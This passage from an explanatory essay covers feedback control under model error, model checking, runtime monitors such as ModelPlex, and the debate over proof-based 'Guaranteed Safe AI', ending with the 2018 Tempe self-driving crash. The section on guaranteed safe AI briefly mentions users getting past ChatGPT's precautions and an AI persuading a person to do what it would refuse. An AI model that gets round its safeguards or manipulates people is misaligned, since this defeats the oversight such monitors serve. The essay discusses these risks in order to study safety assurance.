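A robot that starts on the line now drifts 1.46 cm away after 3 seconds, but the error falls to 0.31 cm after 10 seconds and to less than 0.05 cm after 15. The sum grows until it reaches 10, when the second term supplies the whole correction of 1 cm per second and the error is zero. The same rule would also correct for a push of 3 cm per second or a push to the left, and the robot doesn't need to know what causes the push.

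Most industrial controllers use this idea. *Feedback and Uncertainty* (Guo, 2019) reports that more than 95% of control loops in process industries are of the PID type, which combines the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. It adds that many of them are believed to be poorly tuned.

### The internal model principle

When the error is zero, the controller still has to produce a correction of −1. An accumulator can do this because it keeps its value when nothing is added to it. A rule that depends only on the current error would stop correcting, and the robot would drift off the line again.

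In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the *internal model principle*, a general version for linear systems. A controller that removes the error completely, even after small changes in the system's parameters, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a constant push, that copy is an accumulator, which holds its value when it has no input. To remove a disturbance that oscillates with a known period, a controller needs an oscillator with the same period.

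The controller therefore contains a model of a class of disturbances, but not of their cause. It may fail to remove a disturbance outside that class. For example, if the push grows by 0.02 cm per second every second, the robot settles 0.2 cm from the line. Removing this error takes a second accumulator that adds up the first one's sums, but no accumulator can remove a push that changes at random.

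### When the robot responds differently from its model

*Unmodelled dynamics* are omissions from the model that change how the robot responds to its own commands, such as a flexible arm, a slow motor or a delay. Feedback may amplify their effects, so they can be more dangerous than a constant push, which does not depend on how the robot steers.

Suppose there is no push and the robot corrects its whole error every second (*u* = −*x*). In the model, this removes any error in one second. If each correction actually takes effect a second late, a robot that starts 1 cm to the right has errors of 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and 0 cm. This cycle repeats forever because the robot keeps responding to errors that earlier commands are already correcting. If it corrected 1.2 times its error, the swings would grow by about 10% per second. If it corrected only half, the swings would halve every two seconds, so the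 more cautious rule works even though the model omits the delay.

### The small-gain condition

Engineers can check for this kind of tolerance without knowing exactly what the model omits. They consider signals that oscillate at different frequencies and use two quantities:

- The *relative model error*, Δ, is the difference between the system's real response and the modelled one, as a fraction of the modelled one.
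- The *complementary sensitivity*, *T*, is how strongly the controlled system, according to the model, follows an oscillating target. If *T* = 1, it reproduces the full size of the target's movement.

A disturbance caused by the model error travels round the feedback loop and comes back multiplied by *T*Δ, where *T* is the loop's complementary sensitivity and Δ is the relative model error. If |*T*| × |Δ| is less than 1 at every frequency (the *small-gain condition*), the disturbance shrinks each time and the system remains stable. A loop whose complementary sensitivity peaks at 2 therefore tolerates any stable relative model error smaller than 0.5. At least one error of size 0.5 would prevent the loop from settling.

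For the late corrections, |Δ| is close to zero for slow signals and reaches 2 for commands that reverse every second, because the robot then moves opposite to the predicted direction. With the rule *u* = −*x*, |*T*| is 1 at every frequency, so |*T*| × |Δ| reaches 2 and the condition fails. With *u* = −0.5*x*, |*T*| is only 1/3 at the fastest frequency, and the product never exceeds 2/3.

The condition guarantees stability if the robot corrects less than two-thirds of its error, but a robot with this delay is stable if it corrects any fraction below 1. The condition is stricter because it has to cover every modelling error of the same size, not only a delay.

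Designers need to start with a model of the system, a reliable limit on its relative error at each frequency, and knowledge that the error is stable. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, describe the usual assumption that the system lies within a small ball around a known model. They note that the need for reliable error limits led to a separate research field in the 1990s. The guarantee doesn't apply to a system outside the ball, just as guarantees in worst-case planning don't apply outside the uncertainty set.

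Even when the guarantee holds, uncertainty reduces how well feedback can suppress disturbances, as *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981) showed. The small-gain condition suggests why. At frequencies where the model could be wrong by more than 100%, *T* must be less than 1, so the controller has to respond weakly there.

### Optimal controllers with no margin for error

A controller can be optimal for its model and still fail if the model is slightly wrong. In the standard problem, the system is linear, the noise follows a bell curve, and the goal is to minimize the average squared error plus the squared control effort. If the sensors report only part of the state, the best controller keeps a running estimate of the state and acts as if the estimate were exact. This is one of the few partially observable problems that a computer can solve exactly and quickly.

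If the sensors measure the whole state exactly, the optimal controller is guaranteed to keep the system stable at any motor strength above half of what the model assumes. John Doyle showed in 1978 that there is no such guarantee when the controller has to estimate the state.

Doyle's example is an unstable system with two state variables, one motor and one noisy sensor. Suppose the disturbances are 60 times as intense as the sensor noise, and the designers weight errors 60 times as heavily as control effort. By his formulas, the system becomes unstable if the motor is more than 1% stronger than the model assumes. Increasing both figures shrinks this margin toward zero. The controller uses the assumed motor strength to predict the effect of its commands, so an error in that strength also makes its estimate of the state wrong.

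Doyle concluded that designers have to test each design's margins separately. He also suggested designing the estimator as if there were more noise than there is, so that it relies less on its model.

### Adaptive controllers

An *adaptive* controller adjusts its own parameters while it works. Unmodelled dynamics can make this adjustment dangerous, even though it seems to reduce the knowledge needed beforehand. Suppose the robot with late corrections increases the fraction of the error it corrects whenever an error remains. If the line is slightly wavy, some error always remains, so the fraction keeps rising. Once it exceeds 1, the delay missing from the model makes the robot unstable.

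Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, found a similar fault in adaptive algorithms of the time. Certain oscillating targets, or disturbances the controller could not measure, made it respond more and more strongly until it excited fast dynamics missing from the model. The journal's editor wrote that the paper had caused discussion for years, and printed a commentary after it by Karl Åström, a leading researcher in the field.

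Researchers have since modified the algorithms, often by limiting how far the parameters can move. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues claim such a solution for linear systems whose whole state is measurable. Choosing the limits still requires some knowledge of the system.

### Bode's integral

Feedback has another limit, even with a perfect model. Suppose the robot's corrections take effect on time and it corrects its whole error every second, but the line is wavy. Each second the robot arrives where the line was a second earlier. If the line takes a minute to swing back and forth, the robot's error is only a tenth of the size of the swing. But if the line jumps between 1 cm left and 1 cm right every second, the robot is always on the wrong side, 2 cm away. Driving straight ahead would leave an error of only 1 cm. Feedback reduces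 the error when a full swing takes more than six seconds and increases it when the swing is faster.

Hendrik Bode found the general rule in the 1940s. Let |*S*(ω)| be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. Lecture notes by Chen give the result for systems that are stable without control and respond weakly enough to fast signals, as most mechanical systems do:

∫₀^∞ ln |*S*(ω)| dω = 0

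Where feedback reduces disturbances, the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies them is negative, so the logarithm must be positive at other frequencies, where feedback amplifies them. For example, suppose a controller reduces disturbances tenfold at all frequencies up to 1 hertz. If it can spread the amplification evenly between 1 and 5 hertz, it multiplies disturbances there by 1.8, but if it is limited to the range from 1 to 2 hertz, it multiplies them by 10.

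If the system is unstable without control, the integral is positive, so the amplification outweighs the reduction. Stein (2003) warned that many of the most dangerous uses of automatic control involve unstable systems whose errors grow too fast for a person to correct.

### The Xie–Guo limit

These results assume that designers have a fairly good model. Xie and Guo asked how much feedback can achieve when the system's response is almost completely unknown. They studied

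*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*)) + *u*(*t*) + *w*(*t*+1)

where *x* is a single number that the controller measures exactly, *w* is a bounded disturbance, and *f* is an unknown function. The only restriction on *f* is a limit *L* on its slope, apart from jumps of bounded size:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L*|*x* − *y*| + *c*

Xie and Guo proved that a single feedback law can keep *x* bounded for every such function if *L* is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. At or above that value, every feedback law fails for at least one function. The limit comes entirely from not knowing *f*, since a controller that knew *f* could cancel it with *u* = −*f*(*x*), however steep it was. Similarly, under the data-rate theorem, a controller that knows the dynamics can offset any rate of growth if its sensors supply enough bits.

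The controller has to learn *f* from the places it has already visited. In the formulas given by Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, it finds the visited position nearest to its current one, assumes that *f* has the same value at both, cancels that value, and aims for the middle of the range visited so far. (Once it is close enough to a visited position, it aims for its actual target instead.)

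A limit exists because *f* can differ from the estimate by up to *L* times the distance to the nearest visited position. If the error is large enough, the system lands outside the visited range, where the controller has even less information. Suppose the system has visited only two positions, 1 unit apart, and jumps and disturbances are too small to matter. If *L* = 2, the estimate at the newer position can be wrong by 2 units. The system may then land 2 units from the middle of the range, which is 1.5 units beyond its edge. The table continues the calculation, assuming the worst possible *f* at each step.

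| Step | Distance beyond the old range, *L* = 2 | Distance beyond the old range, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 1.375 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 26.9 |

With *L* = 2, the range stops growing when it is 5.6 units wide. With *L* = 3, it is 49 units wide after four steps and eventually doubles at every step.

The proof in Li and Shi (2017), in *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, shows where the exact number comes from. If *Rₘ* is the width of the range after *m* expansions, then in the worst case, ignoring a constant,

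*Rₘ*₊₁ = *L*(*Rₘ* − *Rₘ*₋₁) + *Rₘ*/2

Suppose the width grows by a constant factor λ each time. Then λ² − (*L* + 1/2)λ + *L* = 0. For slopes above 1, this equation has a real solution only if (*L* + 1/2)² ≥ 4*L*, which means *L* ≥ 3/2 + √2. Below that value, the solutions of the recursion oscillate around zero. The width of a visited range can't shrink, so the expansion has to stop.

No other control law can do better. The values of *f* at unvisited points are not yet determined, so for any given law, one can choose them one at a time to push the system outwards. Together, the chosen values define a fixed function for which that law fails.

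### How extra knowledge and faster feedback change the limit

Knowing something about the shape of *f* helps. If the controller can work out *f*(−*x*) from *f*(*x*), each visit to a point gives it information about *f* at two points, and the limit rises from 2.91 to 4.

Feedback can fail even if only one number in the model of the response is unknown. Guo's survey describes a system in which the response is an unknown number θ times a known function that grows like *x*ᵇ, with normally distributed noise. Feedback can stabilise the system if *b* is below 4. If *b* is 4 or more, the system has some chance of diverging faster than exponentially under any feedback law. Without noise, control would be easy for any *b*. Noise causes small errors in the estimate of θ, and the steep function amplifies them before further data can correct them.

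More frequent measurement also helps, because errors have less time to grow between corrections. Guo describes a continuously changing system that the controller measures every *h* seconds. The system's unknown response grows at most in proportion to *x*, with slope *L* per second. Feedback can stabilise every such system if *Lh* is below 1.39, but not if *Lh* is above 7.53. If *L* is 1 per second, measuring once a second is enough, but measuring every eight seconds is not. The survey does not settle the cases in between.

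### Systems with many variables

*A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, preprint, August 2026) extends the limit to systems in which *x* has several components. It treats control as a game in which an adversary chooses the response after seeing each command. For every number of components *d*, there is a critical slope Γ*_d*. A single feedback law stabilises every system with a slope limit below Γ*_d*, without using the value of that limit. When the limit is Γ*_d* or higher, every law fails for some system, even without disturbances.

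| Number of components | Critical slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 + √2, about 2.91 |
| 2 | between 1.4 and 2.91 |
| 100 | above 1, below 1.141 |
| 1,000 | above 1, below 1.020 |

The critical slope never rises as components are added, and for large *d* it is approximately 1 + (ln *d*)/(2*d*). This is probably because a range on a line has only two ends, while in many dimensions there are many directions in which the system can move away from everywhere it has been. With 100 components, feedback can't handle every function that increases differences by 14.1% per step.

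These figures apply if any component may affect any other in an unknown way. If designers know that each component of the response depends only on the matching component of *x*, they can control each one separately, and the limit for each is 2.91 again. Knowing which variables do not interact therefore helps a great deal, even if the responses are unknown. Liu is the preprint's only author, and others need to check its long proofs.

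### Agents with discrete choices and irreversible steps

Most of this theory assumes that the agent can make corrections of any size and reverse them later. An agent that chooses between routes or tools can use integral action only in part. Suppose a delivery robot is always 2 minutes late because of a slow lift. Without knowing about the lift, it can add up its lateness and leave a little earlier each day until it arrives on time. If the robot is instead 40 minutes late on the 5% of days with ice, its average lateness is also 2 minutes. The same rule would make it leave about 2 minutes early every day, and it would still be about 38 minutes late on icy days.

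An agent can also use accumulated error to decide when to switch actions. At the locked door described earlier, each attempt takes 10 seconds and another entrance is a minute away. A robot that leaves after six failures spends at most 120 seconds, twice as long as one that knew the door was locked. If the door opens within six attempts, going to the other entrance would not have been quicker. The robot needs to know how long each option takes and be able to leave the door, but it needs no variable for locks and no probabilities.

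The small-gain condition is harder to transfer, because it relies on small model errors having small effects. With discrete choices, a model that is wrong only about one patch of ice can still predict a time that is off by 40 minutes. The condition remains useful for the motors and steering that carry out the agent's choices.

Irreversible steps are the most serious obstacle. Xie and Guo's controller learns by going outside the range it knows, and the theorem guarantees only that it will eventually stop doing so. In the example with *L* = 2, the range grew to 5.6 times its original width before it stopped. If a staircase is 3 units away, the robot may fall down it before learning to avoid it. Liu notes that the final bound on the state may depend on the unknown function and the size of the disturbances, so the designers can't calculate it in advance from the slope limit alone. To rule out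 a fall, they need to know before the robot moves either where the stairs are or the limits on the jumps and disturbances as well as the slope.

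## Model checking and the assumptions behind a proof

Before the robot moves, designers can use a program to search every way a plan could unfold in a model and check whether any of them leads to a fall. Computer scientists call this *model checking*. If the search finds no fall, it proves that the plan cannot lead to one in the model. The proof applies to the courtyard only if the model's assumptions hold there.

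### An exhaustive search

A model checker needs a property to check and a *transition model*, which lists the possible states and which states can follow each one. Engineers usually write the property in *temporal logic*, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. □*P* means that *P* is true at every step, and ◇*P* means that *P* is true at some step. "The robot never falls" is □(not fallen), and "the robot eventually gets inside" is ◇(inside).

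Suppose a robot's program is to push a door until it opens, and the door may be locked. The model has three states: outside an unlocked door, outside a locked door, and inside. Pushing an unlocked door takes the robot inside, and pushing a locked one changes nothing. To check ◇(inside), the program does the following:

1. It starts with the two states in which the robot may begin.
2. It adds every state that can follow, until it finds no new ones.
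3. It looks for a path that continues forever without reaching "inside".

The checker finds such a path, in which the robot pushes a locked door forever, and returns it as a *counterexample* that shows the designers what to fix. Suppose they change the program so that the robot goes to another entrance after six failures. The model must now include the number of failures, so it grows to nine states. Every path now ends with the robot inside, and the checker reports that the property holds.

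This is a proof because the search covered every path, whereas a test covers only the paths the testers try. But the model has no state in which the other entrance is locked too. If it is locked, the robot may stay outside despite the proof.

### The courtyard with probabilities

A probabilistic model checker calculates the probability that a property holds. Once the robot's policy is fixed, each state in the model has fixed probabilities for the next state, and the checker adds up the probabilities of the paths that satisfy the property. Suilen and colleagues note that this is the same calculation as evaluating a policy in a Markov decision process.

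Suppose the designers require the robot to arrive within 10 minutes with a probability of at least 0.99. In temporal logic, this is P≥0.99(◇≤10 arrived). The table shows the results for crossing the courtyard without a check.

| Model | Probability of arriving within 10 minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No ice | 1 | Proved |
| Ice on 5% of days (the true frequency) | 0.95 | Rejected |
| Ice on 1% to 20% of days | 0.80 to 0.99 | Rejected |

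The first result proves that the robot arrives on time on every path in a model without ice. The result is mathematically correct, but the robot will still be late on one day in twenty.

The second result shows that crossing falls short of the requirement if ice forms on 5% of days. The probability of 0.95 also depends on nothing else delaying the robot. If a crowd held it up for 15 minutes on some other days, the true probability would be lower.

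The third result shows that the designers do not know enough to prove that the plan meets the requirement. The plan could still meet it, though barely, if ice formed on exactly 1% of days. The checker rejects the plan because the requirement has to hold for every frequency in the range.

Going indoors meets the requirement with probability 1 in all three models. So does checking for ice first, provided the check is never wrong, because the trip then takes at most 7 minutes.

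### Too many states

The number of states grows quickly as designers add detail to a model. For example, a robot that can be on any of 1,000 floor squares, with 100 battery levels and ten doors that are each open or shut, has about 100 million states. Adding one pedestrian, who can stand on any square, raises the total to about 100 billion. Researchers call this growth the *state-explosion problem*, and Suilen and colleagues report that it often makes the full model impossible to build.

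One remedy, *statistical model checking*, simulates random runs of the model instead of searching it completely. If 299 runs all arrive on time, the designers can say with 95% confidence that the model's probability of on-time arrival is at least 0.99. This is much faster, but it replaces the proof with a statistical estimate. Because the runs are drawn from a model that omits ice in the courtyard, even a million of them would not reveal the omission.

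The arithmetic can also go wrong. Many checkers start with a rough estimate, improve it repeatedly, and stop when the changes become small. A robot that never stops moving and has a 1 in 10 million chance of falling at each step is certain to fall eventually. A checker that starts with an estimate of zero gets 0.0000001 after its first pass. If it stops when the estimate changes by less than one in a million, it reports that the robot will almost certainly never fall. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that two established tools, PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl, used an unreliable stopping rule of this kind for models with ranges of probabilities. Their method avoids the problem in most of the cases they cover by tracking how far its current estimate could be from the true answer.

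### Writing the assumptions down

Designers can make a proof more informative by leaving an uncertain number in the model as a symbol. The checker then returns a formula for this *parametric model*. For example, if ice forms on a fraction *q* of days, an agent that crosses arrives on time with probability 1 − *q*, so the 99% requirement holds only if *q* is at most 1%.

If the robot checks first, but the check misses ice on a fraction *m* of icy mornings, the probability of arriving on time is 1 − *qm*. If *q* could be as high as 20%, the requirement holds only if *m* is at most 5%. The designers can test whether the check meets that limit by icing some paving and running it repeatedly, which is easier than testing a claim that the robot is safe.

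An *interval model* gives each uncertain probability a range, as in the last row of the table. As with the uncertainty sets in worst-case planning, no choice of ranges can make up for an outcome missing from the model.

Physical systems also move continuously, so they have infinitely many states. Engineers often verify them with a *theorem prover*, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes one called KeYmaera X, which helped to verify obstacle avoidance for ground robots, railway systems and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its formulas have the form

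*A* → [α]*S*

This means that if the assumptions *A* hold at the start, the safety condition *S* holds after every possible run of the system α.

Platzer's example is a ball dropped from height *H*. The safety condition is that the ball never rises above *H*. This is false without further assumptions, since a ball thrown upwards from *H* rises above it. Platzer therefore assumes that the ball starts at rest, gravity pulls downwards, and each bounce reverses the ball's velocity without loss.

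The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. If *x* is the ball's height, *v* its velocity and *g* the strength of gravity, the invariant is

2*gx* = 2*gH* − *v*²

It is true at the start, when *x* = *H* and *v* = 0. While the ball is in the air, changes in height and speed offset each other. A bounce changes the sign of *v* but not *v*². Since *v*² is never negative, *x* can never exceed *H*.

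A real ball loses speed at each bounce, so it doesn't fit the model. It still stays below *H*, but the proof no longer applies to it. The designers can fix the proof by assuming only that a bounce never increases the ball's speed. The equals sign in the invariant becomes "at most", and the conclusion still follows. Nobody has to measure how bouncy the ball is, because the weaker assumption covers every real ball that bounces on a still floor, though not one that somebody kicks.

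Platzer also points out that renaming the file for the bouncing ball "car" and proving it again would not make any car safer.

### Shields

A proof can also limit an unverified controller, such as one that learns by trial and error. A *shield* is a program that uses a model to work out which actions are safe in each state and blocks the others, leaving the controller to choose among the safe ones.

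To enforce the requirement of arriving within 10 minutes, a shield would block the crossing whenever the probability of ice is above 1%, even if the controller had learned from a few lucky weeks that crossing is always fastest. But if the shield's model leaves out ice, it marks the crossing as safe every day and never blocks it.

Platzer describes a similar arrangement in which a learning program runs inside a verified "sandbox". A later version also steers the system back towards behaviour that the model describes well. To do this, the program must detect that it has left the region where the model is accurate.

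### ModelPlex

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving a *runtime monitor* from a verified model. The monitor is a program that checks during operation whether observations still fit the model. The method also produces a proof that the monitor checks the right conditions.

Their example is a water tank that holds *m* litres and must never overflow. A controller reads the water level *x* and chooses a flow *f*, positive for filling and negative for draining. It acts at least once every ε seconds. The verified controller never drains the tank faster than 1 litre per second or fills it faster than (*m* − *x*)/ε. Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 95 litres and the controller acts every 10 seconds. It may then add at most 0.5 litres per second, which would bring the level to exactly 100 by the time it acts again.

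ModelPlex derives three monitors from such a model.

- The *controller monitor* checks each command before the valves carry it out. If the software that actually runs the tank asks for 0.8 litres per second, the monitor replaces this with a safe command. It does the work of a shield.
- The *model monitor* checks whether the model can explain the latest reading. If *t* seconds have passed, the new level should be the old level plus *ft*.
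- The *prediction monitor* checks whether a command would still be safe if the tank departed from the model by up to a stated amount before the next reading.

The model monitor can detect conditions that the model omits. Suppose the water level is 95 and the controller adds 0.5 litres per second for 10 seconds, but the level then reads 97 instead of 100. The model includes no leaks, so under it that flow can't produce a reading of 97. The monitor reports a departure from the model but doesn't identify the cause. Mitsch and Platzer note that in practice the monitor has to allow some margin for effects that the model simplifies, such as the influence of the water level on the flow.

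Checking only whether the tank has overflowed would be simpler, but it would detect the problem after the damage has happened. The model monitor can also react too late. If somebody leaves a hose running into the tank at 0.2 litres per second while the controller adds 0.5, the level rises from 95 to 102 litres before the next reading. The prediction monitor prevents this if the designers have allowed for an unexplained inflow of up to 0.2 litres per second. It then limits the controller to 0.3 litres per second, so the level reaches at most 100 litres.

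These formulas use exact numbers, which computers can only approximate. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) therefore extended the chain of proofs from the model down to the machine code in *VeriPhy* and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs don't show that the physical environment matches the model, which the monitors check during operation. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) adapts the monitors to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state.

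### What the proof covers after a departure

While the monitors detect no violation, the proof applies to the real tank even if the model leaves out a great deal, at least at the moments when the sensors take a reading. Rust, for example, can't make the tank overflow without affecting the level or the flow, and the monitors check both. But rust could still spoil the water, which the safety condition doesn't cover.

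When the model monitor detects that the tank has departed from the model, the original proof no longer applies, and Mitsch and Platzer describe the system as potentially unsafe. How much assurance remains depends on how large the departure is.

If the departure is no larger than the designers allowed for, and the prediction monitor approved the last command, the tank has not overflowed yet. The system then switches to a fail-safe action from the verified model, such as draining at 1 litre per second. With the hose adding 0.2 litres per second, the tank loses 0.8 litres per second and stays safe.

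If the departure exceeds the limit, there is no guarantee, and the fail-safe action is only the best available effort. A burst pipe that adds 2 litres per second would overflow the tank before the next reading and keep it overflowing even with the drain open. Mitsch and Platzer state that guarantees are impossible if the real system could be arbitrarily far from the model.

So the designers can leave out hoses, pipes and rain as long as they have a limit on the combined effect of everything they leave out. Likewise, a monitor that checks the courtyard robot's wheels every half metre could detect ice that the model omits, but stopping the robot would prevent a fall only if the ice can't tip it over within that half metre.

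### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs of this kind for advanced AI systems. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification. The certificate may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that gets closer to such a limit with more computation.

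Their main argument is that testing alone is not enough. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. A million miles of safe driving is good evidence about a self-driving car only until other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

But a proof depends on its model in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. If this means listing every condition that could matter, it runs into McCarthy's qualification problem.

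Andrew Dickson, one of the proposal's critics, argues that nobody can model the physical world well enough for the threats that matter most. Proofs are about symbols, and the available models of people, diseases and societies are only rough approximations. Even perfect laws of physics would not be enough, because a prediction also requires detailed data about the current state of the things involved. In the terms used here, the laws are general knowledge and the missing data are local variables. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that modelling the effects of new DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

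Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be reliable without being exact. Her example is a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the temperature does stay below 50 degrees, a proof based on the model holds, whatever the exact temperature is. Researchers call such a model a *sound over-approximation* because it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. The weaker assumption about the bouncing ball works the same way.

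In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Martinez Suñe added that the proposal doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

These replies answer the demand for an exact model, but they don't show that useful conservative models exist for the hard cases. A model in which crossing the courtyard takes anywhere from 2 to 60 minutes covers ice, snow and crowds, but even the 60-minute limit is false if the robot can get stuck in wet cement. The checker also can't use that model to prove that the robot will arrive within 10 minutes. A tighter model would allow the proof, but the designers would need to know more about the courtyard to be sure that the model was sound.

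A commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, made this the main objection. The commenter found it "risible" to claim that models could be both sound and informative enough to be useful, and called the approach vaporware. Another commenter replied that this was unfair less than a year after the proposal, since ARIA (a British government research agency) and others were already funding projects that should test it.

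Monitoring an AI while it runs is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while the real system fits the model. ModelPlex, for example, uses monitors to check that fit. The same critic approved of monitoring but mistakenly thought that a real guarantee would make it pointless. Ammann's version of the proposal includes such monitoring, with a switch to a trusted backup system if the observations stop fitting the model.

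Supporters have a stronger case in narrow domains, where designers can choose what they need to prove. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gave the example of a machine that makes DNA. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. The proof wouldn't cover the board's judgement about which sequences are safe, so designers wouldn't need a model of the human body. They would still need a model of the machine and of the ways someone might tamper with it.

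The critic complained that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is necessary. The DNA machine partly answers this, because a narrow proof can block one route by which a general AI might cause harm. Such a proof doesn't help when the harm comes through ordinary conversation. One reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Until someone can do both, a proof can't cover an AI that persuades a person to do what the machine would refuse to do.

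## Detecting a surprise and recovering from it

ModelPlex derives monitors from a verified model to check whether each reading is possible under that model. Many models rule out hardly any readings and only make some less probable than others. A monitor for such a model needs a threshold for how improbable readings can be before it raises an alarm.

Suppose a delivery robot measures its wheel slip ten times a second and subtracts the slip its model predicts. On dry paving, the differences follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. On ice, which the model leaves out, they follow the same curve centered on 1 unit instead, so most readings on ice would be unremarkable on dry paving.

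### Delay and false alarms

The simplest alarm goes off when a single difference exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 3.09 units, one reading in 1,000 on dry ground exceeds it, which at ten readings a second means a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. On ice, the alarm goes off after an average of 5.5 seconds. Raising the threshold to 4.5 units reduces false alarms to about one per eight-hour day, but it also increases the average delay on ice to 7 minutes, longer than the 2 minutes the robot needs to cross the courtyard.

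An alarm that adds up the differences works much better. The standard method is called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". If *e*(*t*) is the latest difference, the running total is

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + *e*(*t*) − 0.5)

and the alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a threshold. The 0.5 is half the shift that the designers want to detect. On dry ground the total keeps falling back to zero, while on ice it rises by an average of 0.5 per reading.

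| Average time between false alarms | Delay on ice, single readings | Delay on ice, running total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 1.0 second |
| 8 hours | 7 minutes | 2.2 seconds |

The number of readings the running total takes to detect a change is roughly the logarithm of the number of readings between false alarms, divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence per reading. Eight hours between false alarms is 288,000 readings, and log₂ 288,000 is 18.1 bits. Each reading on ice contributes 0.72 bits on average, so the rule predicts a delay of 25 readings, or 2.5 seconds.

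Because of the logarithm, designers can make false alarms far rarer with a small increase in delay. But even a small delay can be too long. If the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and has to turn back within half a metre of reaching the ice, it has 1 second. The designers then need the more sensitive alarm, which would go off falsely on about 70% of dry crossings. Ice forms on only 5% of days, so only about 7% of the crossings with an alarm would involve ice, and people may well start to ignore the alarm.

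Driving at half speed would give the robot 20 readings in the same half metre. If slip is just as visible at that speed, the designers could raise the threshold until false alarms came only once every 3.3 hours, but each crossing would take 4 minutes instead of 2.

The alarm relies on a model of its own, which can also leave something out. All these figures assume that the errors on dry ground are independent. If each error lasted for two readings, the running total that gives one false alarm every eight hours would give one every 4.5 minutes.

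### Conditions that do not affect the readings

If a condition leaves the readings exactly as the model predicts, the divergence is zero, and any alarm goes off just as often with the condition as without it, whatever its threshold and however much computing it uses. For example, a robot with worn-out brakes drives normally until it has to brake. If it first brakes at the top of a staircase, the first unexpected reading comes too late to prevent a fall.

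Designers can add a sensor or have the robot do something that reveals the condition, such as braking on level ground before it goes near the stairs, but only if someone already suspects a problem with the brakes.

A good controller can also keep a badly chosen monitor from detecting a condition. For example, once integral action has cancelled a steady sideways push, a monitor that measures only the robot's distance from its line will detect nothing wrong, but one that compares each steering command with the resulting movement will still detect a discrepancy.

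### What makes a fallback safe

After an alarm, the agent needs a *fallback*, a simple behaviour for when its model no longer fits. Common choices are stopping, going back the way it came and asking a person. Designers have to choose the fallback without knowing what will trigger it, so it should be safe for as many causes as possible. Stopping in an empty corridor is safe whether the cause is a worn wheel, a wet floor or a faulty sensor. But braking hard on ice may make the robot fall, and if it stops on a railway crossing, a train may hit it.

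The fallback also has to be available when the alarm goes off. A robot that moves at speed *v*, with an alarm delay of *t* and a braking deceleration of *a*, needs a clear distance ahead of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

An agent moving at 0.5 metres per second, with a delay of 2.2 seconds before it brakes at 0.25 metres per second squared, needs 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6 metres to stop. The plan has to keep that distance clear at every step, including steps where the model predicts no trouble.

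Two accidents on public roads show how detection and fallbacks can fail in practice.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed timeline.

The car's program classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then predicted its path from its class and its earlier positions. For instance, it predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking. The program could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman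 as one.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
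| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the program stopped using the object's earlier positions. The woman was moving steadily across the road. A program that retained her positions could have kept a running total of the mismatches between those positions and its predictions, even without a category for jaywalkers.

The program limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.7 mph, and it still had that distance a little over 2 seconds before impact. A correct prediction at any time in the three seconds before that point could have prevented the collision.

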